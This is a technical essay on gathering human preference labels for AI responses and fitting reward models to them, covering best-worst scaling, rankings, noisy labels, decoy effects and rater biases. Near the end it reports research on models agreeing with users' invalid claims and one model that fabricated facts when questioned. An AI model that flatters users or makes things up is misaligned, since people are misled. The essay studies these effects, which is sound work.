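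Santhanam and Shaikh's results for chatbot replies were less favorable to best-worst scaling. When raters scored replies relative to a reference answer worth 100, agreement was 0.95 for readability and 0.92 for coherence. Agreement was 0.75 and 0.80 with their version of best-worst scaling, and 0.59 and 0.77 with a six-point scale. Their version had raters put the replies in a complete order, so it tested full rankings. The shared reference number may also have produced some of the agreement by drawing scores toward 100. Ranking was the quickest format, taking 32.5 minutes on average, while scoring against a reference took about 43. Van Miltenburg and colleagues mention that a later team repeated the experiment with similar results.

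Their own reproduction did not confirm the original results. Across 1,800 judgments, a system that fills in a template came out best on grammar, coherence and avoiding repetition, though it had come out worst on all three in the original experiment. Agreement between raters fell from 0.47 to between 0.04 and 0.20, and the team thinks both experiments may have been too small. Both papers call the method best-worst scaling, but raters saw only two summaries at a time, so choosing the best also determined the worst, and the labels were pairwise. The failure is a reason to distrust small crowd studies of long texts in general, but we can learn little from it about choosing among four.

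A rating scale may also be good enough. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, used repeated rounds of best-worst labels to sort product reviews by how positive they were. They decided that this was too expensive for large collections, so they tested six rating screens as cheaper substitutes, using 100 reviews and collecting ten labels per review on each screen. A plain slider did best overall, though a seven-point scale performed almost identically. Both had a correlation of 0.88 with the reviewers' own star ratings. Splitting the question into one scale for positive feelings and another for negative ones made raters less consistent.

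Han and colleagues cite an estimate that best-worst labeling takes about 4.5 times as long as assigning a category. If the estimate is per label, the difference in time per item is much smaller, because one best-worst label covers four items.

Raters also agree more on pairs than on ratings, but part of the difference can come from pairs having fewer possible answers. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), raters agreed on 57% of labels when they compared two responses and on 44% when they scored a single response from 1 to 5. The comparison had three possible answers and the score had five, so chance alone would produce more agreement on the comparison. If raters used all the options equally often, agreement corrected for chance would be 0.36 for pairs and 0.30 for scores, a much smaller gap.

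The usual score counts the best and worst picks equally, though one may be more reliable than the other. Haider, Perschl and Rehbein (2025), in *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling*, had people read reports that Bavarian foresters wrote in 1845 and pick which of four described the most abundant animal and which the least. After correction for chance, average agreement was 0.59 for the best pick and 0.60 for the worst, but individual pairs of raters varied. One pair scored 0.51 on best and 0.65 on worst, and another scored 0.73 and 0.55. Haider and colleagues thought that the worst was easier to identify, probably because of their particular texts. In the deposit task, D's invented law makes the worst pick easy, but without D the choice between B and C may be arbitrary. Agreement is worth reporting separately for the two picks.

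None of these studies had raters pick the best and worst of several complete answers from an AI assistant. The closest is *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), in which two of the researchers used best-worst labels to grade how strongly single sentences from model responses praised the user. There seems to be no well-known public dataset of whole assistant responses labeled only by best and worst. The evidence for the format therefore comes from studies of words, phrases, summaries and other short texts. Using it for assistant responses is reasonable, especially when they are short and similar in quality, but it may not work as well.

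### PRISM: rating up to four responses with a slider

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, chose ratings over rankings. Their 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. Each then held about six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial. Participants wrote their own prompts, so they didn't have to guess at someone else's intentions when judging the answers, a problem Ouyang and colleagues had raised.

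The opening message went to up to four of 21 models, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so that participants wouldn't try to match their earlier scores. They received no guidelines about what makes a response good. The model with the highest rating continued the conversation, and ties were broken at random. At each later turn, the participant rated two responses from that model.

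Kirk and colleagues preferred sliders partly because ratings can be turned into rankings but not the reverse. A slider also records how strong a preference is and whether the best response was any good. They concede that it takes more thought, adds noise and makes different people's ratings harder to compare. In one analysis, they treated ratings within five points of each other as ties, which is sensible when nobody can see the numbers. Participants did spread their ratings out, though. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that the highest and lowest ratings in an opening turn typically differed by 52 points.

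To limit fatigue and keep length from swaying the ratings, the researchers instructed the models to answer in 50 words or fewer. The median response was slightly longer, at 57 words, in the sample that Chen and colleagues analyzed. Raters can realistically read four responses of this length with care. But PRISM can't show whether people would like an answer such as B, with its six headings and template letter, because the instruction ruled out such answers.

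After the whole conversation, participants looked back at their first message and the response they had rated highest. They scored that response on seven qualities: values, creativity, fluency, factuality, diversity, safety and helpfulness. Then they used statements beginning "I chose this response because" to score how important each quality had been in choosing it over the others, or marked the quality as not applicable. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated for every quality except safety. Participants may have found it hard to separate what was good about a response from why they had picked it.

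The delay is a weakness because participants had spent several more turns with the winning model before they explained their choice, and a later mistake or a pleasant exchange could affect their view of its first answer. In PRISM, participants scored their reasons for choosing a response, but their written feedback, 29 words on average, was about the whole conversation.

### OpenAI's ranking task

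OpenAI's consultation in 2025 used full rankings. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that the researchers had written or selected. Every prompt came with four responses. Three represented different realistic opinions about how best to answer, and GPT-4o supplied the fourth. Participants ranked the four responses and explained their choices. They also scored criteria that the researchers had prepared for the prompt and wrote their own.

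Participants could write their explanations in their native language. This was a good choice, because people writing in a second language may give only the reasons they have words for. The prepared criteria, however, could limit the explanations, since someone who has just scored a list of considerations for one prompt may reuse its wording to explain the next ranking.

A full ranking suited the purpose because a partial one would have been harder to compare with the ranking that a model derived from the Model Spec. But a ranking, like a best-worst label, doesn't show how good any of the responses were. Only the written explanation could show that a participant disliked all four.

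OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention whether the software shuffled the four positions, or whether participants could rank two responses equally. Shuffling matters because one response always came from GPT-4o. If that response had a fixed position on the screen, a preference for the position would look like a preference for the default answer.

OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each behavior in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. A participant could rank a response containing erotica first without having to think about how to keep such content away from children.

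## Turning choices into scores and reward models

Five raters look at the four deposit answers, and each picks the best and the worst:

| Rater | Best | Worst | Preferred out of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | D | Unknown |
| 2 | A | D | Unknown |
| 3 | B | D | B |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 5 | C | D | C |

Raters 1 and 2 picked neither B nor C as best or worst, so only three of the five raters ranked one above the other. Two of those three favored B.

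### Counting the picks

The simplest way to score a response is to count:

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

Three of the five raters picked A as best and none picked it as worst, so A scores 3/5, or 0.6. B scores 0.2, C scores 0 and D scores −0.8. Because every rater makes one best pick and one worst pick, the scores in a candidate set always add up to zero, so four excellent answers could get the same scores as four terrible ones.

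R Documentation's *Tools for Case 1 best-worst scaling*, the manual for a statistics package, gives a second score, the square root of the ratio of best picks to worst picks. This score doesn't work for A or B because nobody picked either as worst, which would mean dividing by zero. Subtracting worst picks from best picks avoids that problem but hides whether raters disagreed. C scores 0 because one rater picked it as best and another picked it as worst, but an answer that nobody picked as either would also score 0.

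In *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) measured how large a difference between two scores must be to be meaningful. They used 3,207 English terms, each with about 80 best-worst labels. For any two terms, they took the labels that implied an order and checked how often raters agreed on it. Raters agreed on the order more often than chance once the scores differed by about 0.07. With only five raters, a single pick changes a score by 0.2, which is B's lead over C. If rater 3 had picked C as best instead of B, C would have ranked above B.

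### The Bradley-Terry model and the training loss

Counting gives no score to an answer that nobody has judged, and a reward model has to score millions of those. Reward models are therefore usually trained with the Bradley-Terry model, whose formula for a pair is:

chance of preferring A to B = exp(*s*A) / (exp(*s*A) + exp(*s*B))

Here *s*A and *s*B are the two scores, and exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(*s*A) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*A − *s*B))), so only the gap between the scores matters. With no gap, the chance is 50%. A gap of 0.5 gives 62%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

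Training minimizes a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the model scores A two points above D and the rater picks A, the loss is only 0.13. If the rater picks D, it is 2.13. Each label raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's, with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave to that choice, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. Surprising labels therefore have the most influence, including those caused by rater mistakes.

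The same formula can produce scores for the four deposit answers alone. The five raters' labels imply 25 pairwise preferences. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to them, with D's score set to 0, gives scores of about 3.6 for A, 2.7 for B and 2.0 for C. Counting puts the answers in the same order.

This fit depends heavily on rater 4, who preferred D to C. If rater 4 had picked D as worst, D would have lost every comparison. Lowering D's score would then always improve the fit, so the calculation would never reach a final value. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) describes software that prevents this by adding made-up comparisons between each item and an imaginary one. These give every item a finite score and pull all the scores closer together. The pull is strongest when there are few raters, which is also when a response is most likely to win or lose every comparison.

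### Models for rankings and best-worst choices

The Plackett-Luce model, which Mukherjee and colleagues used in their work on choosing candidate sets, is a common model for full rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the rater picks the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of the scores of all responses still available. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

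Suppose responses A, B, C and D have scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1. The chance that a rater picks A first is 47%. The chance of then picking B from the remaining three is 55%, and the chance of preferring C to D is 73%. Multiplying these gives a 19% chance of the ranking A, B, C, D. A rater who picks A as best and D as worst could also have had the ranking A, C, B, D in mind, which has a 13% chance. Adding the two gives a 32% chance that the rater picks A as best and D as worst.

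*Probabilistic Models of Set-Dependent and Attribute-Level Best-Worst Choice* (Marley, Flynn and Louviere, 2008) defines a model specifically for best-worst choices, called the maximum difference model, or maxdiff. It treats the best and worst picks as a single joint choice. Four responses allow 12 combinations of a best and a worst, and the chance of each is proportional to exp(score of the best − score of the worst). For "A best, D worst", this value is exp(2), or 7.4. The values for all 12 combinations add up to 22.9, so the chance of "A best, D worst" is 7.4/22.9, which is again 0.32.

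In this joint model, the label affects the formula only through the best pick's score minus the worst pick's score. The fitted scores therefore depend only on how many more times raters picked each response as best than as worst. If the model is right, the simple count at the start of this section keeps all the information from the labels needed to fit the scores.

People probably don't choose this way, since they would have to weigh up all 12 combinations. In 14 years of presenting the method, Louviere, Flynn and Marley found almost nobody who said they did. A more natural description is that the rater picks the best response first and then the worst of those left. The chance of picking A as best is still 47%. For the worst pick, the model reverses the signs of the scores, so the response with the lowest score becomes the most likely choice. D then has a 63% chance of being picked as worst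 from B, C and D, so the chance of picking A as best and D as worst is 0.47 × 0.63, or about 30%.

Most software packages that offer a "MaxDiff" model actually use the best-then-worst version, as de Palma and Kilani (2023) point out in *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*. They also prove that if raters report the top and bottom of a ranking they hold in their heads, their best and worst picks can't both follow formulas of the kind this version uses unless all the options are equally good. In the example, D's chance of being the worst once A is removed is 67% under the Plackett-Luce model and 63% under the best-then-worst model.

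*Models of Sequential Evaluation in Best-Worst Choice Tasks*, a study of consumer choices, found that people more often pick the worst option before the best. The second pick followed the options' scores more closely than the first, and best and worst picks came from different processes. Raters comparing page-long answers may behave differently, but it is sensible to check whether best and worst picks give similar scores before combining them.

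For these four answers, the choice of model makes little difference:

| Model | Chance of "A best, D worst" |
|---|---|
| Joint maximum difference | 0.32 |
| Plackett-Luce, adding the two possible rankings | 0.32 |
| Best first, then worst | 0.30 |
| Worst first, then best | 0.29 |
| Five separate Bradley-Terry pairs, multiplied | 0.24 |

### Why implied pairs are not separate observations

The last row of the table uses the most common shortcut, which splits the label into its five implied pairs and treats each as a separate Bradley-Terry choice. The probabilities are 0.62 for A over B, 0.73 for A over C, 0.88 for A over D, 0.82 for B over D and 0.73 for C over D. Their product is 0.24, which is too low because the five results are linked; a rater who picks A as best settles three pairs at once.

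Deciding each of the six pairs among the four answers independently, using these chances, could produce a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With these scores, the results would form a consistent order only 57% of the time. A best-worst label can never contain a circle, so the shortcut assigns 43% of the probability to results that cannot occur.

The 25 implied pairs in the example came from five people, so treating them as 25 independent judgments will make the scores look more certain than they are. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives formulas for the size of this effect in full rankings. When the responses are equally good, the formulas imply that the six pairs from a ranking of four responses carry only about as much information as 3.6 independent pairs, and the 36 pairs from a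 ranking of nine carry about as much as 11.

The same person's labels on different prompts also tend to resemble each other. *Estimating preferences for a dermatology consultation using Best-Worst Scaling* mentions a standard correction that widens the margins of error to account for this. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) takes a stricter approach and uses each response in only one pair. This makes the pairs from a ranking independent under the Plackett-Luce model, but a ranking of four responses then gives only two pairs instead of six.

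The shortcut can also bias the scores when the labels are best-worst choices. These labels leave out the middle pair, and which responses end up in the middle is not random. Full rankings avoid this bias because they include every pair. Under the Plackett-Luce model with the scores above, a rater prefers B to D 82% of the time, but B wins 84% of the time among the best-worst labels that reveal their order. Collecting more labels will not remove this difference. Khetan and Oh (2016) explain in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* that treating all the implied pairs in incomplete rankings equally can lead to wrong scores even with unlimited data.

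They recommend keeping only the pairs in which the preferred response's exact rank is known. For the label "A best, D worst", this keeps A over B, A over C and A over D. It drops B over D and C over D, so the worst pick adds no pairs.

That seems a lot to give up to remove a bias of two percentage points. Khetan and Oh were mainly concerned with large sets, where the exact calculation is impractical. A best-worst label is compatible with 5,040 full rankings of nine responses, but with only two rankings of four. For small sets, a developer can use one of the best-worst models directly and keep both picks.

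### Training on several pairs from one prompt

Ouyang and colleagues encountered the dependence between pairs when they trained InstructGPT's reward model. At first, they shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset, where a response from a set of nine appeared in eight separate pairs. The reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning it fitted its training examples too closely and did worse on new ones.

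They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step and averaging their losses. In the deposit task, a best-worst label would contribute the average loss of its five pairs. Averaging prevents a set of nine responses, with its 36 pairs, from counting six times as much as a set of four. Handling the pairs together also saves computing time, because the reward model processes each response only once.

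Averaging doesn't make the pairs independent, but Zhu and colleagues showed that for full rankings this has little effect on the scores. They compared InstructGPT's method, which splits each ranking into pairs, with fitting the Plackett-Luce model to the whole ranking. Both methods converge to the right scores as data accumulate, but the Plackett-Luce fit needs somewhat fewer labels. For equally good responses, the paper's formulas imply that splitting into pairs increases the variance of the scores by about 6% with four responses and 14% with nine. These results assume that raters choose as the Plackett-Luce model describes and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, whereas a real reward model also learns its features.

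Zhu and colleagues found a more serious problem in how developers use the scores. A kind of response that rarely appears in the data may get a high score by luck, and a system that always picks the highest score will tend to pick such responses. They constructed an example with four possible responses in which this strategy does badly on average no matter how many labels there are. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each score solves this problem. They think the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point during training serves a similar purpose.

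Developers lose more information if they keep only each rater's best-worst pair. For the five raters above, the remaining pairs are A over D twice, and B over D, A over C and C over D once each. A and B each win every pair they appear in, but no pair compares them, so the data can't show which is better. The full labels favored A over B by three to one.

Keeping only this pair also exaggerates the gaps between scores. If A scores 1 and D scores −1, a rater shown only those two prefers A 88% of the time. But if a rater sees all four answers and picks A and D as the two extremes, in either order, the joint model predicts that A is the best 98% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model trained on those pairs would give a gap of 4 instead of 2, and every other gap would double too. The order would still be right, but doubling the rewards has the same effect during reinforcement learning as halving the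 penalty for moving away from the starting model. Zhu and colleagues analyzed complete rankings and did not test this shortcut, so how much it matters in practice with human labels remains an open question.

### What the scores mean

Adding 10 to all four scores would not change any of the chances, because every formula in this section uses only the differences between scores. The scores therefore have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting their reward model's scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged 0.

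Raters compare answers only to the same prompt, so the labels also don't determine how scores for different prompts compare. If a reward model gives a deposit answer a score of 3 and a poem a score of 1, the deposit answer isn't necessarily better.

The size of a gap is also hard to interpret, because it reflects both how much better one response seems and how consistently raters choose. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* explains that most models can't separate the two, so researchers usually set the amount of random variation to 1 and measure everything else against it. Suppose two groups of raters prefer A to D equally strongly, but the second group is tired and its judgments vary twice as much. The first group picks A 88% of the time, for a gap of 2, and the second picks A 73% of the time, for a gap of 1. A developer who saw only the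 scores might conclude that the second group cared less about invented laws.

Outright mistakes have a similar effect. If 30% of the first group's labels were reversed, A's share would fall from 88% to 65% and the gap from 2 to about 0.6, but A would still be ahead. As long as mistakes are random and affect fewer than half the labels, the gaps shrink but the order stays the same.

### What happens when labels are wrong

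Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this by training reward models on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs. Wu reversed a random 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the training labels and, at each level, trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) five times and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) three times. All the models then scored the same 8,552 test pairs, whose labels Wu had not changed.

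The experiment used two main measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the rater's preferred response higher. The reward margin is how much higher the preferred response scores than the other one, on average.

Accuracy barely changed at first. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It dropped to chance only at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The margin shrank much faster, halving with about 16% of the labels reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. These two percentages are estimates from a curve drawn through the five levels tested. Wu concludes that a developer who watches only accuracy could miss serious damage.

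The Bradley-Terry model predicts the shrinking margin, which makes it less worrying than it may seem. If about 20% of the labels were reversed, a perfectly fitted model would halve a gap of 2 but still put every pair in the right order. It would be less certain, as it should be with less reliable labels. Wu's results fit this explanation. The share of test pairs that the smaller model got right with high confidence fell from 39% with clean labels to almost none when 50% were reversed, while confident mistakes did not increase.

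Changes in how the model orders pairs are better evidence of harm than changes in accuracy. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model ordered 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels. With 30% reversed, it ordered 20% differently. Most of these changes don't affect overall accuracy because some turn a right answer into a wrong one and others do the opposite. However, two models trained on clean labels from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs, so the reversed labels don't account for the full 11%.

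Wu also mentions a 2024 paper by Shen, Sharma and Qin that seems to conflict with this, finding that reward models tolerate random reversals of up to 30 or 40% of labels. The two findings are compatible if tolerating reversals means staying accurate, since Wu's models also lost little accuracy at 30%. Accuracy matters more for choosing the best of several responses or ranking models, because these uses require only the right order. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, but a developer can partly compensate for smaller gaps by weakening the penalty.

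#### Choosing the best of many responses

Wu tested whether the damage carries over to a model's output by using best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model made its pick from 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64 answers, and a reward model trained on clean labels then scored the chosen answers.

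With clean labels, selection improved the grade by 0.335. The gain shrank as Wu reversed more labels, and at 50% selection was no better than picking an answer at random. This is unsurprising, because labels reversed half the time contain no information. The results at lower reversal rates are more useful, but the test favors the reward model trained on clean labels, because the judge had learned from the same labels. Human judgments of the winning answers would have been stronger evidence.

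With every reward model, including the one trained at 50%, the top answer's score rose as the number of answers grew. Wu calls this an illusion of improvement. It would happen even with random scores, since the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of four. A developer should therefore not judge the selected answers by the scores of the reward model that selected them.

#### Mistakes on close pairs

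Raters' mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly, because it is easier to pick the wrong response when the two are close. Wu tested the effect of uneven mistakes by reversing 30% of the labels in two other ways. Reversing the pairs with the largest margins left the reward signal largely intact, but reversing those with the smallest margins almost destroyed it for both models. In the second case, the smaller model ordered 40% of the test pairs differently from the one trained on clean labels, nearly as many as when 50% of labels were reversed at random.

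Wu's explanation is that reward models learn mostly from close pairs. This is surprising because a wrong label on a clear pair is more unexpected, so the loss should make it change the scores more. The pattern appeared in both models, so it is probably not an accident, but the reason needs more investigation. If the pattern holds for larger models, the average error rate of a group of raters would be a poor guide to how much harm their mistakes do. That result would also support Zhao and Jun's policy of collecting extra labels on close pairs.

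#### How much of this applies in practice

The experiment reversed labels in a dataset that already contained mistakes, so even with 0% reversed, not all the labels were correct. The researchers who made HH-RLHF agreed with its raters only about 63% of the time. Wu takes this to mean that 10 to 15% of the original labels were wrong, which looks too low. If every pair had a right answer and both sides made independent mistakes at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply that each was wrong about 25% of the time. Some of the disagreement may instead be a difference of opinion.

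Developers often use reward models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Wrong labels hurt the larger of Wu's two models less, and they might hurt bigger models even less, but two models that differ in design as well as size aren't enough to establish a trend.

Wu's test labels were also cleaner than a developer's would be. If the same raters had supplied both the training and test labels, both sets would contain mistakes. With 30% of labels wrong, the smaller model's measured accuracy would be about 55%, down from about 67% with clean labels. A developer would have no clean result to compare this with and might conclude that the prompts were difficult.

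Statistical tests can detect the damage from reversed labels. Wu trained five models at each level of reversal and applied the method from *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data*, which detected the damage even when 10% of labels were reversed. A simpler test with one model per level detected it about two thirds of the time at 10% and every time at 20%. Both tests need comparison models trained on labels known to be clean, which developers rarely have.

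Large errors can therefore go unnoticed for a long time. Wu cites UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset that had a bug in its scores. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. The dataset had been public for months before someone found the bug by reading examples by hand.

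## What a choice does and does not say about preferences

Reversed labels are mistakes that more careful raters would make less often. A correct label can also mislead a developer, because picking the best and worst of four answers reveals only a small part of what the rater thinks of them.

### The best of four bad answers

The worst of four answers can be harmful or merely dull, just as the best can still be bad. In the deposit set, the worst answer is D, which could mislead the tenant in a dispute. If D were removed, the same rater might mark C as worst because its two sentences are dull. Both choices produce the same kind of label, so a reward model can't learn from the label alone that one answer was harmful and the other only dull.

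One remedy is to let raters reject all the responses. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* reserve "neither response is valid" for pairs in which both responses deserve a 1 or 2 for helpfulness. If both could be better but neither has a critical error, the rater still has to choose, so a recorded preference may be between two mediocre responses.

People can become harder to satisfy while still preferring the same models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of fixed model versions from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Among votes that picked a winner,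 the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

The same voters became stricter over time, and newcomers were stricter from their first recorded vote than people who had arrived earlier. Better models probably raised everyone's expectations. The rise in strictness persisted after controls for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, but the data contain no prompt text, so people may have asked harder questions in ways the controls missed. Chen and colleagues suggest using fixed pairs of models as a reference. When they subtracted the monthly change measured on other models' pairs, the average trend fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

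Comparisons are steadier over time than separate scores, but they may be easier to sway with style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the losing answer in a pair to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. AI judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing the pair, but in only 9% when scoring each answer separately. A difference in tone stands out when two answers are side by side. Separate scores may also have been less affected by the rewriting partly because they are less sensitive to all differences, including real ones. Human raters might behave differently from these judges.

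It is unclear how much the missing information about absolute quality harms training. He and colleagues found that pairs of good answers had an advantage over pairs of poor ones even when the score gap was the same, as with 9 against 7 and 3 against 1. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found only small differences, which favored the good pairs for one model and the poor pairs for another. However, the two answers in each of its pairs had identical scores, which left little for either model to learn, so this is weak evidence against the earlier result.

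### Which difference caused the choice

A label doesn't record which of the many differences between two answers mattered to the rater. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student wanted small classes, not a name that comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard Bradley-Terry model starts by treating every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause of the choice.

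Suppose a reward model scores answers on just two features, brevity and asking a useful question, and answer A scores one point higher than answer B on both. The label "A over B" suggests only that the two weights add up to more than zero. Weights of 1 and 0 fit, as do 0 and 1, or 2 and −1, which would penalize useful questions. Real models use thousands of features, many of which vary together. For example, models trained on human judgments tend to favor longer responses, as Chen and colleagues note in their study of PRISM, but longer responses often contain more information too.

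A developer can change one feature at a time, such as by showing B with and without its headings. This works only for features that someone thinks to test and can change without affecting the rest. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead ask a language model for reasons to choose each option, condense the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and restrict the preference model to those dimensions. In experiments with about 900 people, this improved predictions of new choices about moral dilemmas and movies. Letting people correct the model's inferences could improve the predictions further.

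Neither experiment used AI responses. For AI responses, 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14 to 17% for moral dilemmas, movies and wines. Some of the remaining variation is probably in wording that no rater cares about. But the dimensions come from reasons a language model identifies as plausible, so they would miss an unexpected cause of raters' choices, such as an answer's position on the screen.

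### The other answers on the screen

The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is available. If raters choose A twice as often as B from a pair, they should also choose A twice as often as B from a set of four.

Near-copies break the assumption that adding an option doesn't change the relative odds of choosing the others. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of choosing between the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of people choose "dog" over "cat", "dog" should keep half the votes when "feline" is added, because "feline" means the same as "cat". But a model that makes this assumption and assigns all three equal value would predict a third of the votes for each.

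The same can happen in the deposit task. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to C, and the developer adds a paraphrase of A. The 60% now split evenly between the two versions, so C leads the best picks with 40%, against 30% for each version of A. Asking for the worst answer as well solves the problem here. The raters who prefer A mark C as worst, which gives C a score of −0.2 and each version of A a score of 0.1. Repeated sampling from one model often produces near-copies, which is a practical reason to collect worst picks.

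An extra option can also help the one it resembles. Researchers usually test this decoy effect with a design that Huber and colleagues introduced in 1982 and *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes. People choose between two comparable products, such as one with better quality and one with a lower price. The researchers then add a third product that is clearly inferior to one of the two but not to the other. This decoy should make no difference, but it draws choices toward the product that is clearly better than it. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) defines a strict version of the effect, in which the decoy reverses which of the original two people choose more often.

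A decoy for B would be another long answer with a template letter, but with mistakes in the letter. B is better than this decoy in every respect, but A isn't, because it has no letter. If raters behaved like the shoppers, adding the decoy would make them more likely to choose B over A.

The available tests on text use AI judges. Tripathi and colleagues showed Llama 3 models two responses together with a third, then replaced the third. The models reversed their ranking of the first two in 7 to 17% of cases. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, because the test did not repeat any comparison unchanged. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) measured this inconsistency in an AI system that sorted bank customers' messages into categories. Adding a near-copy of a category changed the top choice for 15% of messages, compared with 5 or 6% for other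 additions. The near-copy took choices away from the category it resembled, which is the opposite of the decoy effect.

Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test with people choosing among AI responses, so it is unknown how often the other answers on the screen change a human label. Near-copies, which a developer can remove before raters see the set, look like a bigger risk than decoys.

A more ambitious remedy is to model the effect. *DeepHalo* (2026) models a response's value as a base value plus adjustments for each other response on the screen and for combinations of them. With four responses on the screen, each has eight terms, including its base value. Estimating these terms requires data in which the same response, or similar ones, appear in different sets.

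### Taste mixed with belief

One rater may mark D as best because they like answers that give a definite deadline, and another because they believe the seven-day rule is real. Both give the same label, but the second would probably change it after looking up the law.

People often favor answers that appear to be backed by evidence. On a platform where users compare AI answers that draw on web searches, *Search Arena* (2025) found that irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

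Other raters judge citations more carefully. *SciArena* (2025), which covers questions about scientific literature, found that users preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. Raters can see such a mismatch on the page, but they have to open a source to check whether it supports a claim. People who ask about research may also know the literature better.

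*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those responses contained an error. Most errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers, and two users picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, questioned the model until it made something up. The sample is small, but it illustrates how much a label depends on what the rater knows.

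The style of advice people like best may not help them judge facts. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several ways of phrasing AI advice on whether a claim was true. The most popular style produced no reliable gain in accuracy, and the style that improved accuracy most was about average in popularity. Every style made participants more confident, including those that didn't make them more accurate.

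The remedy is to ask about facts separately. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters classified one sentence at a time as accurate, inaccurate, disputed or unsupported, using online research, an AI fact-checking assistant or both. This is much slower than picking a favorite, but a developer could use it to remove answers like D before asking people which of the others they prefer.

### Agreement with the user

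Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with the user because it is flattering or because the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tried to separate these explanations in three datasets. An AI grader rated how strongly each response agreed with the user's claims, and the researchers compared the preferred responses with the others:

| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap (more − less) |
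|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Even without the ties, Community Alignment is split almost evenly. The preferred response agreed more in 52% of its remaining pairs, compared with 59% in each of the other two datasets.

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 4 points in Community Alignment. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The paper concludes that human feedback doesn't generally teach models to flatter people, which seems too reassuring for Chatbot Arena.

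The task may explain part of the difference. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own messages, so they are the ones being corrected when an answer corrects the user. HH-RLHF raters pretended to be the user, and Community Alignment raters chose among answers that differed in values. But the datasets also contain different claims and responses, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the task.

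If users in a dataset are usually right, a reward model may learn from justified agreement to score agreement highly even when users are wrong. The paper recommends checking how often the claims in a dataset are valid and rebalancing the dataset before training.

### First impressions and later use

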